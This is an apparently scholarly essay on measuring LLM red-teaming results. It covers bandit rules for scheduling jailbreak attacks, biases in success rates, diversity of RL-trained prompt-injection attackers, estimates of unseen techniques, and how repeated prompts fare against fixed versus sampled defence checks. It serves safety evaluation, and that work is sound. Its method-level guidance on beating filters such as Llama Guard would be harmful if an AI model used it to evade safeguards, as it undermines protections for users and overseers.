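Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars separate finding a failure from measuring how often failures happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the first task falsification. The second is failure probability estimation, which requires a stated distribution of the conditions the system will meet:

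P(failure) = the average, over conditions drawn from that distribution, of 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not

Adaptive search tries to falsify the claim that a model is safe by moving away from typical prompts towards ones that work. A success therefore proves that a failure exists, but doesn't directly show how common such failures are. A prompt that works nine times in ten might be one that only a skilled attacker would write, or one that ordinary users send every day.

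The share of attempts that succeed during a search doesn't estimate this frequency either, because it depends on when the search stops. Suppose an attacker fails 39 times and then finds a prompt that works 90% of the time. If the attacker stops there, the success rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If the attacker sends the same prompt 100 more times, the rate rises to about 65%, although the target is the same.

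Success rates per attempt can be misleading, as the human competition shows. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded with a filter called PromptGuard. The difference probably comes from the attackers' skills, or from how much they had learned by then, since the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over all of GPT-Red's attempts. The formula for repeated tries does not hold for an attacker that learns as it goes, so the 63% chance of a success within 2,000 attempts that it would give for this rate is not reliable. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might do much better, especially if GPT-Red has settled on a limited range of techniques.

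A team can properly measure the elicitation probability of the prompt a search ends with by sampling fresh responses to it. This probability is a lower bound on worst-query risk for any attacker who could find the prompt, but it doesn't measure other weaknesses. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored.

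A team may want to correct for the way the search chose its prompts. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) discusses the same problem in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it crash. It points to a method from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each find by one divided by the chance that the search would include it. That chance is hard to calculate when a language model writes each prompt after reading the results of all the earlier ones.

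Failed searches are even harder to interpret. *STADS* (2018) warns that a program may still have vulnerabilities after a long fuzzing campaign without a crash, and proposes estimating the chance that the next input will reveal something new. In one campaign, that chance was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours, so the tester could expect to run about 50 million more inputs before discovering anything new. This estimate covered only what that fuzzer was likely to find.

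A failed automated search is weak evidence that a language model resists adaptive attacks. The search by Nasr and colleagues failed in nine of the 29 shared scenarios after 800 attempts at each, and people succeeded in all nine. If the 800 attempts had been independent, the rule of three would have put the chance of success per attempt below 0.4%. But they were steps in one search, so they count as a single draw. At the 95% confidence level, one failed run is consistent with a search that succeeds up to 95% of the time.

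A team can get a tighter limit by running the whole search several times from independent starts and treating each run as one try. If ten runs of 800 attempts all fail, the chance that another such run would succeed is below about 26%. Forty runs of 200 attempts use the same budget, and if they all fail, the limit is about 7%, but it applies only to an attacker who gives up after 200 attempts. Since Nasr and colleagues' search gained little after 200 attempts, the shorter runs are probably the better use of the budget. Neither limit covers an attacker who uses a different search method.

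## Choosing the next attack from earlier results

A team with several attacks can use the results of earlier attempts to choose the next attack. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler chooses among several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn the rates only by playing. In red teaming, each attack is an arm with an unknown chance of success. The team can explore by trying an attack it has few results for, or exploit what it already knows by trying the attack with the best record.

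Always choosing the attack with the best record so far can leave a tester stuck on a weaker one early. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes three options, or "arms", that succeed 90, 80 and 70% of the time. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two tries, a player using this strategy may never switch. The two untried arms keep their starting estimate of 50%, and further play only lowers the worst arm's estimate to about 70%.

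### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, picks each attack with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The team describes what it knows about each attack's success probability with a Beta distribution, the same family of curves that SABER fits to goals. Every attack starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The team then repeats three steps:

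1. Draw one random value from each attack's Beta distribution.
2. Make an attempt with the attack that drew the highest value.
3. Add 1 to that attack's first parameter if the attempt succeeded, or to its second if it failed.

Suppose there are three attacks, A, B and C, and the first draws are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.48. The team tries A, which fails, so A moves to Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third. The next draws are 0.21, 0.57 and 0.80. The team tries C, which succeeds, so C moves to Beta(2, 1), with a mean of two thirds. B is still at Beta(1, 1). The chance that C draws the highest value in the third round is

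∫ 2x × x × (2x − x²) dx = 0.6, with x running from 0 to 1

where 2x is the density of C's draw at x, and the other two factors are the chances that B and A draw less than x. The same calculation gives B 30% and A 10%. One failure has made A unlikely to come next, but has not ruled it out.

With longer records, the method stops trying attacks that are clearly worse. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one arm has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, another in 400 of 1,000, and a third in two of five. Thompson sampling picks the first arm 82% of the time, the second almost never, and the third 18% of the time. The second and third arms have the same observed success rate of 40%, but only the third could still turn out to be better than the first. The simpler ε-greedy rule usually picks the arm with the best record and otherwise picks one at random, so it explores the second arm as often as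 the third.

All of these rules need successes to learn from. Suppose a team has 30 attacks, one of which works 1% of the time and the others 0.1%. After ten tries of each, there is a 68% chance that nothing has worked. Thompson sampling then has no evidence favoring any attack, so it spreads its attempts almost evenly. It shifts to repeating particular attacks only as successes arrive, which may take most of the budget when successes are rare.

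### Thirty attacks and five attempts per goal

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests several ways of ordering 30 published attacks. The targets were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2 tested both alone and behind each of three defences. The goals were the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. For each goal, a scheduler put the attacks in order, and a program ran them until one succeeded or five had failed.

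The simplest scheduler ranked the attacks by their success rates on 50 other requests. The second gave GPT-4o those rates, along with descriptions of the attacks and the target, and asked it to rank the attacks for the current goal. The third was Thompson sampling, which started from the same rates and updated them after each goal. The fourth combined GPT-4o's ranking with a running count of each attack's successes and failures.

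On GPT-5.2 without a defence, ranking attacks by past success reached 36% of the goals at the first attempt, 69% within three attempts and 77% within five. GPT-4o's advice raised these figures to 39%, 74% and 79%, a gain of two to five percentage points. The differences were larger behind some defences. The table gives the share of goals reached at the first attempt and within five.

| Defence around GPT-5.2 | Past success | Past success and advice | Thompson sampling | Advice and running count |
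|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, 77% | 39%, 79% | 43%, 78% | 44%, 80% |
| Backtranslation | 12%, 62% | 31%, 67% | 25%, 62% | 39%, 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 27%, 51% | 27%, 54% | 26%, 55% | 28%, 55% |
| Llama Guard | 3%, 19% | 5%, 28% | 5%, 25% | 14%, 35% |

Feedback helps most when a defence changes which attacks work. With the Llama Guard model screening requests and responses, the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the strongest. A scheduler that used only the past record still tried the former top attack first on every goal.

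Where the old ranking was still good, Thompson sampling did worse than following that ranking. Its first attempt succeeded 86% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 92% for the old ranking, and 50% of the time on Gemma-4-26B, compared with 59%. A likely reason is that the researchers gave the past record the weight of only five tries, although it came from 50 requests. An attack that had worked on 90% of those requests therefore started at Beta(5.5, 1.5). That distribution is wide enough that one of the 29 other attacks would fairly often get a higher draw. Giving the record more weight would have protected a good ranking but slowed the recovery from a bad one.

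With no past record, a random order of attacks reached 19% of the goals on GPT-5.2 within five attempts, and Thompson sampling reached 64%. As it worked through the 100 goals, Thompson sampling learned most of what the past record would have provided. Across five orderings of the goals, the share it reached within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the target and defence.

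When the target was undefended GPT-5.2, GPT-4o's ranking used about 11,900 tokens per goal, more than three times as many as the attacks, although about 90% of its input came from a cache. A team that pays by the token might do better to spend that money on more attacks.

The study doesn't show whether trying different attacks works better than repeating the strongest one, because no scheduler ran the same attack twice on the same goal. The five highest-ranked attacks together reached 77% of the goals and the first alone reached 36%, but the study didn't measure how many more goals four extra tries of the first would have reached. It also counts one complete run of an attack as a single attempt, though at least one of the 30 attacks rebuilds its prompt and tries again after a failure, so some attempts may already include repeated tries.

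In a larger experiment, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) used bandit rules to choose among 70 attacks on 15 open-weight models. The rules learned from one attempt at each of 9,036 requests and were then tested on 1,239 others. Thompson sampling's success rate was about 37 percentage points higher than that of picking attacks at random. On gpt-oss-20b it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 6% for an attack that averaged 73% across all the models. Drawing five different attacks for each request raised the average success rate to as much as 97%. This experiment also can't show whether repeated tries help, because the targets used greedy decoding, which gives the same response each time a prompt is repeated.

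### When repeats compete with new attacks

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, come closer to a direct comparison. They trained ten attacker models, each for one style such as role play, slang or historical scenarios, and let a bandit rule pick the style for each attempt. The rule could return to the same style on the same goal, although with a new prompt. One version used ε-greedy. The other used an upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the success rate of arms with few tries:

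score = observed success rate + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of attempts so far and n is the number of those that used this arm.

On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ε-greedy used slang in 46% of its attempts, while UCB used no style in more than 24%. ε-greedy did better with one attempt per goal (37% against 30%), but UCB did better with ten (93% against 86%). This fits the idea that variety helps when several attempts are available. On two other OpenAI models, however, the rules finished within two points of each other after ten attempts, with each rule ahead on one model. The judge in these tests only looked for refusal phrases, which tends to inflate success rates.

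In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) let new attacks and repeats compete for the same query budget when testing image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. They had a few distinct search methods, and could also rerun a method from a random starting point or aim it at a particular wrong label. At each step, they added the run that improved the result most per query. With 4,000 queries, reruns of methods already in use took roughly 40 to 60% of the budget, depending on how they measured the size of a change. With 12,000 queries, reruns took roughly 70 to 85%.

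The best division moved towards repeated tries as the budget grew and new attacks ran out. The division built using 17 classifiers worked almost as well on 13 others. These attacks use the classifier's internal gradients, and each restart is a whole new search, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. A team testing a language model can still compare gain per query, because the rule applies both to new attacks and to further tries of old ones.

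### Quick success, the strongest attack and the tail

Bandit rules such as Thompson sampling are designed to maximize the number of successes during the test. That suits an attacker, or a team that needs a demonstration soon. But a team that wants to know which attack is strongest only needs the final answer to be right, so failures during the test do no harm.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare a trial of treatments for a severe disease, where every patient on the worse treatment suffers, with a test of face creams, where only the cream that finally goes on sale matters. They prove that, in the long run, the better a rule's guarantee on losses during the test, the worse the guarantee it can give on the final choice. A rule that avoids losses soon almost stops trying the attacks that look weak, so it is slow to notice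 when one of them only had bad luck. With a very large budget, trying all the attacks equally often is a good benchmark for other methods. With small and moderate budgets, rules designed to collect successes can still choose a better attack than equal testing does.

A method called Successive Rejects falls between the two. It tries all the remaining attacks equally often, drops the one with the worst record, and repeats this until one is left. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes it as nearly optimal for finding the best option. Even so, attacks with similar success rates take many tries to tell apart. If one attack works 5% of the time and another 4%, a team needs about 2,300 tries of each to be 95% sure that the stronger one will have the better record. Reporting both as equally strong would often be more sensible.

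A team should not assume that the attack a bandit chose most often is the strongest. Ziakas and colleagues present Red-Bandit's selection counts as a way to diagnose a model's weaknesses. But on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ε-greedy chose uncommon dialects 71% of the time, while UCB chose historical scenarios most often. The two rules' most frequent choices also differed on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. At least some of these preferences must reflect the rule, or early luck, more than the target.

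When even the strongest prompt rarely works, success counts may be useless, and a forecast can take their place. Jones and colleagues tested this on a choice between two attacker models that write prompts, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed that a Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku prompt, and set a budget that would buy 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts. At a price ratio of ten, for example, the choice might be between 50,000 prompts from Haiku and 5,000 from Sonnet. They sampled 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model and used the Gumbel-tail forecast to predict which model would produce the prompt with the highest elicitation probability within the budget.

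The forecast chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, a modest gain over the 54% achieved by always naming the model that won more often. When the two actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. Many of the settings shared the same prompts, so they are not 223 separate tests. The forecast also tends to overestimate more the further it extends, which probably favours the cheap model, because its forecast always extends further.

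A bandit's overall success rate, like that of any other adaptive search, is misleading for estimating the tail. Suppose one of 30 attacks works 40% of the time and the others 1%, so a randomly chosen attack works 2.3% of the time. A bandit that soon puts 80% of its attempts into the strong attack will succeed about 32% of the time, and that rate mostly measures how quickly it learned which attack was strong.

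### Why the best-looking attack looks too good

Choosing the attack with the best record biases its success rate upwards. Suppose 100 attacks all have a success probability of 5%, and a team tries each one 20 times. Any particular attack has only a 1.6% chance of four or more successes. But the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − 0.984^100 ≈ 0.8

The team will therefore usually have a "best" attack with an observed success rate of 20% or more, at least four times the true rate, even though all the attacks are equally effective.

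To construct an extreme example with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Shukla and colleagues ordered the requests so that the first 129 favoured a weak attack. A team that tried all 70 attacks on those 129 requests and kept the winner would have succeeded on 5.1% of the later requests, against 67.2% for Thompson sampling on the same order. The researchers deliberately looked for a misleading order, and a random sample of 129 requests would seldom give such a poor result. Shuffling the requests before a test is an easy way to reduce this risk.

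Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate this bias from two others. One comes from stopping when things go well. If a team repeats an attack until it first works, on attempt N, and reports 1/N as the success rate, the average report is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

The average estimate is 4.7% for an attack that works 1% of the time and 26% for one that works 10% of the time. The estimates are too high because a lucky success on the first or second attempt counts as a rate of 100% or 50%, while bad luck can't produce an equally large underestimate.

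Adding up successes and attempts over many goals removes this bias if all the goals are equally hard, but creates another if they aren't. Suppose half of 100 goals have a 50% chance of success per attempt and the other half 1%, and the team stops at the first success on each. It will make about 100 attempts on the easy goals and 5,000 on the hard ones. The pooled rate is then 100 successes in 5,100 attempts, or about 2%, while the average chance per attempt across the goals is 25.5%. The team can avoid both biases by counting only the first attempt at each goal, or by making the same number of attempts at every goal, whether or not one has already succeeded.

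The third bias runs in the opposite direction. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) shows that common bandit rules make each attack's observed success rate too low on average. Suppose an attack works half the time, and the team gives it a second try only if the first succeeds. Half the time, the first try fails and the observed rate is 0%. Otherwise, the rate is 100% or 50%, which averages 75%. The overall average is 37.5% instead of 50% because the team retests the attack after a lucky start but not after an unlucky one. Shin and colleagues prove that the net bias can be positive or negative when a team adapts its sampling, stops on success and then picks a winner. A team therefore can't assume that the errors cancel, or correct them with a fixed adjustment.

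### Correcting the estimates

The remedy for the winner is fresh attempts, as in the two-stage design. A hundred are enough to check the 20% winner. The chance of 12 or more successes is less than 1% if the true rate is 5%, and almost 99% if it is 20%.

To estimate the average success rate over all its attacks, the team can reserve part of the budget for random choices. Out of 1,000 attempts, it might use a bandit algorithm to choose 800 and pick the attacks and goals for the other 200 at random. If all 200 fail, the average success rate over the list is below about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. If the team had instead made all 1,000 attempts at random and all had failed, the limit would have been about 0.3%, so using 800 attempts to search for strong attacks makes the estimate less precise.

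The bandit's own attempts can also contribute if the team weights them in the manner of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Let K be the number of attacks, T the number of attempts, Y_t the result of attempt t (1 or 0), and π_t the probability that the rule had given to the attack it picked for that attempt. The estimate of the average success rate is

(1/T) × Σ_t Y_t / (K × π_t)

This is right on average because an attack with selection probability π and success probability p contributes π × p / (Kπ) = p/K to each term, so the selection probability cancels out. With 30 attacks, a success counts as 0.05 if the rule picks that attack 70% of the time, and as 3.3 if the rule picks it 1% of the time. A few lucky successes by rarely picked attacks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

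The weights work only if every attack keeps some chance of being selected. The simulations in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) give each arm a probability of at least 1%. With 30 attacks, this minimum would commit 30% of the budget in advance. With 100 attacks, it would commit the whole budget, leaving none to allocate based on earlier results.

A ranking by past success provides no usable weights, because the attacks at the bottom have no chance of being picked. In Zhou, Wu and colleagues' *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), a language model picks attacks after reading a record of their past success rates and costs, so the selection probabilities are unknown. With either method, the team needs a separate random share of the budget to estimate the average.

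## Counting how many attacks are really different

An automated attacker can write thousands of working prompts, but many may be rewordings of the same few techniques, so a team needs a way to count how many are different. If 1,000 failed prompts are 100 rewordings of each of ten techniques, and a target that resists one wording of a technique resists them all, the team has made only ten draws from the pool of possible attacks. Most tests fall somewhere between that and 1,000 separate draws, because wording affects elicitation probabilities and matters a lot for some defences.

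### Three ways to measure variety

The simplest measures compare words. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) scores a set of prompts as 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU is the average overlap in words between one prompt and another. It notes that earlier work on automated red teaming used the same score. An attacker can raise this score by changing the names and setting of a fictional story while using the same trick every time.

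Embedding measures compare the meanings of prompts, using a separate model that turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual measure of variety is the average of 1 minus this similarity over all pairs of prompts. Swapping synonyms barely changes this score. But the vector represents the whole text, so details of the task, such as email addresses and account numbers, can dominate the comparison, as *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) found that its attacker could easily raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

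The third approach is to label each successful attack by technique and look at how the successes divide among the labels. *ASPIRE* (2026) labels the method of injection, the harm it caused and the place where the attacker hid the instructions. If p_k is the share of successes in category k, and there are K categories, its two measures are

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p_k²

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

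The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes picked at random belong to different categories. The entropy is 0 if all successes are in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly over all K. Here are four invented results with ten categories:

| Division of the successes | Categories found | Gini–Simpson | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% in one, 1% in each of the others | 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
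| 50% in each of two | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 25% in each of four | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10% in each of ten | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A plain count of categories gives the first and last rows the same score. The Gini–Simpson index corrects this, but it is already at 83% of its maximum in the third row, where six categories have no successes. Entropy makes those missing categories more visible, so *ASPIRE* reports both the index and the entropy.

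Labels describe the prompt, not the weakness it exploits. If an attacker adds a role-play opening to a prompt that already worked, a labelling model may record a new technique. A team can test whether the opening matters by deleting it and sending the rest of the prompt several times. If the success rate stays the same, the opening did not help the attack.

### More successes, worse training data

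A more direct test of whether attacks differ is to train the target to resist some of them and see whether others still work. Developers already train models on successful red-team attacks. OpenAI says it built GPT-Red partly because human red-teaming could not supply enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for training.

He and colleagues compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, with a reward for each one that works. Each attacker trained on 560 simulated tasks against two small open-weight agents, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 69% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33% and produced 4,282.

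The researchers then trained fresh copies of each agent on each set of attacks, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training, including two adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three. The last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed themselves and rewarded for new techniques.

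| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | He and colleagues' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

In three of the four set-ups, the agent trained on PISmith's larger set was easier to hijack. The biggest difference, 47.5% against 27.5%, is in the top row.

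This is weak evidence that the larger set was worse. Three of the four gaps between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two tasks. If the two agents in the top row were equally vulnerable, and their results independent, chance would still produce a gap of eight tasks or more about one time in ten. The Llama comparisons are also a poor test of size, because PISmith's set there was only 7% larger (1,783 attacks against 1,671). The experiment does show that 2,850 extra successes produced no visible improvement. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable. The researchers picked them because simple fixed attacks had already worked on them against undefended Qwen3-4B, so the percentages don't apply to AgentDojo as a whole.

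The third attacker produced the most attacks (8,299 against Qwen3-4B) and the most resistant agents, so a large number of attacks did no harm in itself. He et al. think variety explains the difference between the attackers, though they do not claim it is the only cause. To measure variety, they had one language model describe how each successful attack overrides the user's instructions, condensed the descriptions into 32 basic strategies, and had another model grade how fully those strategies explain a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early in training, while the third attacker's reached about 0.6. However, the third attacker's reward used the same kind of score, nobody has checked the grading model against human labels, and the three attackers also differed in how they sampled tasks.

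The experiment concerns how useful attacks are as training data, not how useful they are for estimating risk. A thousand copies of one trick may be poor training data but still give an excellent estimate of how often that trick works.

### Attackers that narrow as they improve

Training an attacker only on success encourages repetition, because reusing a trick that works earns the same reward as finding a new one. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this across three training runs. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model attacked a small Phi-4 model, and both kept learning for 12 rounds. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava then compared the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request with the distance before training.

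By the end of the three runs, the distance had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value. Meanwhile, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original, untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes in the first three rounds of attack-writing to 63% in the last three.

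Part of the fall in distance comes from the attacks getting longer. They grew to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing only attacks of similar length gives ratios of 0.68 to 0.72, which is still a clear decline. The same embedding model produced the technique labels, and no human checked them. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the confidence intervals are too optimistic.

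Embedding distance can miss large differences in how varied two attackers are. By that measure, the attackers in the first and third runs ended equally varied, both with a ratio of 0.63. But at the last update, fiction and hypotheticals made up 79% of successes in the first run and 32% in the third, where three other families had 17 to 30% each.

In two runs the distance rose before it fell, and in one of them it stayed above its starting value for eight of the 24 updates. A team that wants varied attacks could therefore save successful attacks throughout training instead of relying only on the final, most successful attacker.

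Running more attackers in parallel also may not find new types of attack. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, adapted Go-Explore, a search algorithm that records the situations it reaches and returns to them to explore further. They used it to test GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, as an agent that could read files, send email and run commands. Each copy of the search ran for 60 seconds from its own random starting point. About 20 copies found four types of attack. Increasing to 100 copies added no new types, although the number of successful attacks grew from 10 to 54.

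The searches would plateau like this if they could reach only four types. If the four were equally common, a tester would need about eight successes on average to see them all (4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)), and every later success would be a repeat. The types here are kinds of harmful action, such as writing a file or reading a secret, so the agent's 12 tools also limited the number of possible types. When the researchers added a filter for suspicious phrases, only one type got through, however many copies they ran.

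The counts are uncertain. Runs that differed only in their random starting point gave from 0 to 16 alerts, and 70 to 90% of alerts across the study were false positives. The 13 attacks listed in the study as verified step by step all came from other experiments, so some of the 54 may not be real.

### Rewarding variety

The obvious remedy is to pay the attacker for being different. Beutel and colleagues, working at OpenAI, trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo. Their attacker made several attempts at the same goal in a row and earned a novelty reward for each new one:

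novelty = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

Two attacks on the same goal have similar embeddings whatever technique they use, so the researchers first removed the part of each embedding that represents the goal, leaving mostly style. They then multiplied novelty by the reward for success, so that a novel attack that failed scored almost nothing. They also multiplied it by a length penalty to discourage padding.

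| Attacker | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.05 | 96% |
| Earlier novelty reward ("curiosity") | 0.21 | 69% |
| Full method | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method gave up 17 percentage points of success for a large gain in variety. Both it and the success-only attacker still achieved every goal at least once in ten attempts, if a goal counts as achieved when OpenAI's moderation tool flags the response. By a stricter test of whether the response did what that particular goal asked for, the full method succeeded only 3% of the time, so much of the variety in its assigned goals did not show up in the responses. Beutel and colleagues also remark that the curiosity attacker's prompts scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same to a human reader.

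Later work has had similar problems. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attackers tend to exploit the diversity reward. According to He and colleagues, they did this by taking the same trick and changing its letter case, rewording it, or putting irrelevant text in front of it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for low embedding similarity slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goal and raised it on unfamiliar ones, but with some settings it made training collapse. *AutoPI* (2026) instead guides its search with a taxonomy of techniques, so the variety it can find depends on the quality of the taxonomy.

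An attacker can vary its strategies without reaching fewer goals. The attacker that He and colleagues trained to find new strategies hijacked 71% of the practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, slightly more than PISmith did. That figure counts tasks hijacked at least once, so an attacker that changes its approach can hijack more tasks even if a smaller share of its attempts succeed.

### Estimating the techniques still unseen

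Even a good count of techniques covers only those the team has found. Ecologists have the same problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. A common solution is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the German Enigma cipher. Applied to red teaming, let n be the number of successes and f_1 the number of techniques that appear exactly once among them (singletons). Then

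P(the next success uses an unseen technique) ≈ f_1 / n

To see why, take one of the n successes away at random. Its technique is missing from the remaining n − 1 exactly when it was a singleton, which has probability f_1 / n. In symbols, if technique i produces a share s_i of all successes, the average value of the estimate is

Σ s_i × (1 − s_i)^(n − 1)

and this is the chance that a new success would use a technique absent from the first n − 1.

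Suppose a team has 1,000 successes, and eight techniques appear only once. The estimated chance that the next success uses a new technique is 8/1,000, or 0.8%, so the team should expect to need about 125 more successes to find one. If 2% of attempts succeed, that takes 6,250 attempts. The team can compare the cost of those attempts with the cost of having somebody invent a new attack by hand.

The number of techniques that appear exactly twice, f_2, adds further information. If the team has found 30 techniques in total and four of them appear twice, a standard formula puts the typical error of the 0.8% at about 0.4 percentage points. The Chao1 estimator, also from ecology, gives the total number of techniques as

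30 + (999/1,000) × 8² / (2 × 4) ≈ 38

About eight techniques remain unseen, and together they would account for 0.8% of successes. Chao1 tends to underestimate the number of techniques, because those that are rare enough don't appear in the data.

In *STADS*, Böhme applied these estimates to fuzzing, treating paths through a program as species. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had each occurred only once, so about one input in 142,000 would reveal a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred only once, which lowered the estimated rate of new paths to one in 1.3 million inputs. By then the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and six more days raised this only to 99.7%.

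The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains that a fuzzer can use the estimate even if the program never crashes. Every input follows some path through the program, and an unseen crash must lie on an unseen path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a first crash. A refused prompt has no label comparable to a path, so a red team that counts techniques only among its successes gets no estimate from a test in which every attempt failed.

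### When the estimate misleads

The answer depends on how attacks are labeled. All 5,616 successes from the last stage of Tava's runs fell into seven broad families. At most one of those families can have had a single success, so the estimated chance of finding a new family is below 0.02%. If Tava had treated every differently worded prompt as its own technique, most techniques would have had only one success and the estimate would have been close to 100%. Neither estimate is useful. Before it starts counting, a team should define techniques at a level of detail where patching one would probably leave the others working.

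Even a few labelling errors matter, because a mistake easily creates a false singleton. In the example with 1,000 successes, an error rate of 1% could produce ten false singletons, more than the eight observed. A person can check those eight by reading their transcripts, which takes a few minutes.

Repeating attacks also distorts the estimate. Suppose ten attacks, each using a different technique, succeed once during screening. All ten techniques are singletons, so the estimate is 100% and the search has barely begun. If the team then repeats each attack until it has worked several times and counts those successes too, no singletons remain and the estimate falls to zero, although the team has learned nothing about other techniques. The team should therefore count only successes from new attacks, not from repeats.

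The formula also assumes that the attacker's behavior stays the same. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that learn from inputs that reached new code. They found that the usual estimators put the remaining risk much too low, and that reaching the reported level might take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. A language-model attacker that narrows its range of attacks, like Tava's, will find fewer new techniques than its early singletons imply, while one with a novelty reward may find more. The team can avoid the problem by freezing the attacker and drawing a new, independent set of attacks from it.

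Even then, the 0.8% applies only to that attacker, not to a person or a differently trained model. It also weights each technique by how often the attacker comes up with it, which may have little to do with how well it works. A technique behind one in 10,000 of this attacker's successes might succeed nine times in ten once somebody knows about it.

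## Which defences fail to variety and which to repetition

The defence around the target determines whether resending a failed prompt can work. Some developers screen incoming prompts with a classifier, a separate model that labels each one as safe or harmful before it reaches the target. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked prompt reveals nothing, and only a different prompt tests the classifier again. Other defences instruct the target to check each request before answering. The target samples that check along with the rest of its response, so its result can vary, and a prompt that has failed 99 times may still get through on the hundredth.

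### Fixed and sampled verdicts

Let a be the chance that a prompt passes the check, and s the chance that the target then gives a harmful answer. If the defence samples a new verdict on every attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts with the same prompt is

1 − (1 − a × s)^N

If the verdict is fixed, the prompt either always passes or never does, and the chance is

a × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

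which can never exceed a. With a = 5% and s = 50%, a single attempt succeeds 2.5% of the time against either defence. Over 100 attempts, the two defences behave very differently:

| How the team uses 100 attempts | Sampled verdict | Fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 100 times | 92% | 5% |
| 20 prompts, 5 times each | 92% | 63% |
| 100 prompts, once each | 92% | 92% |

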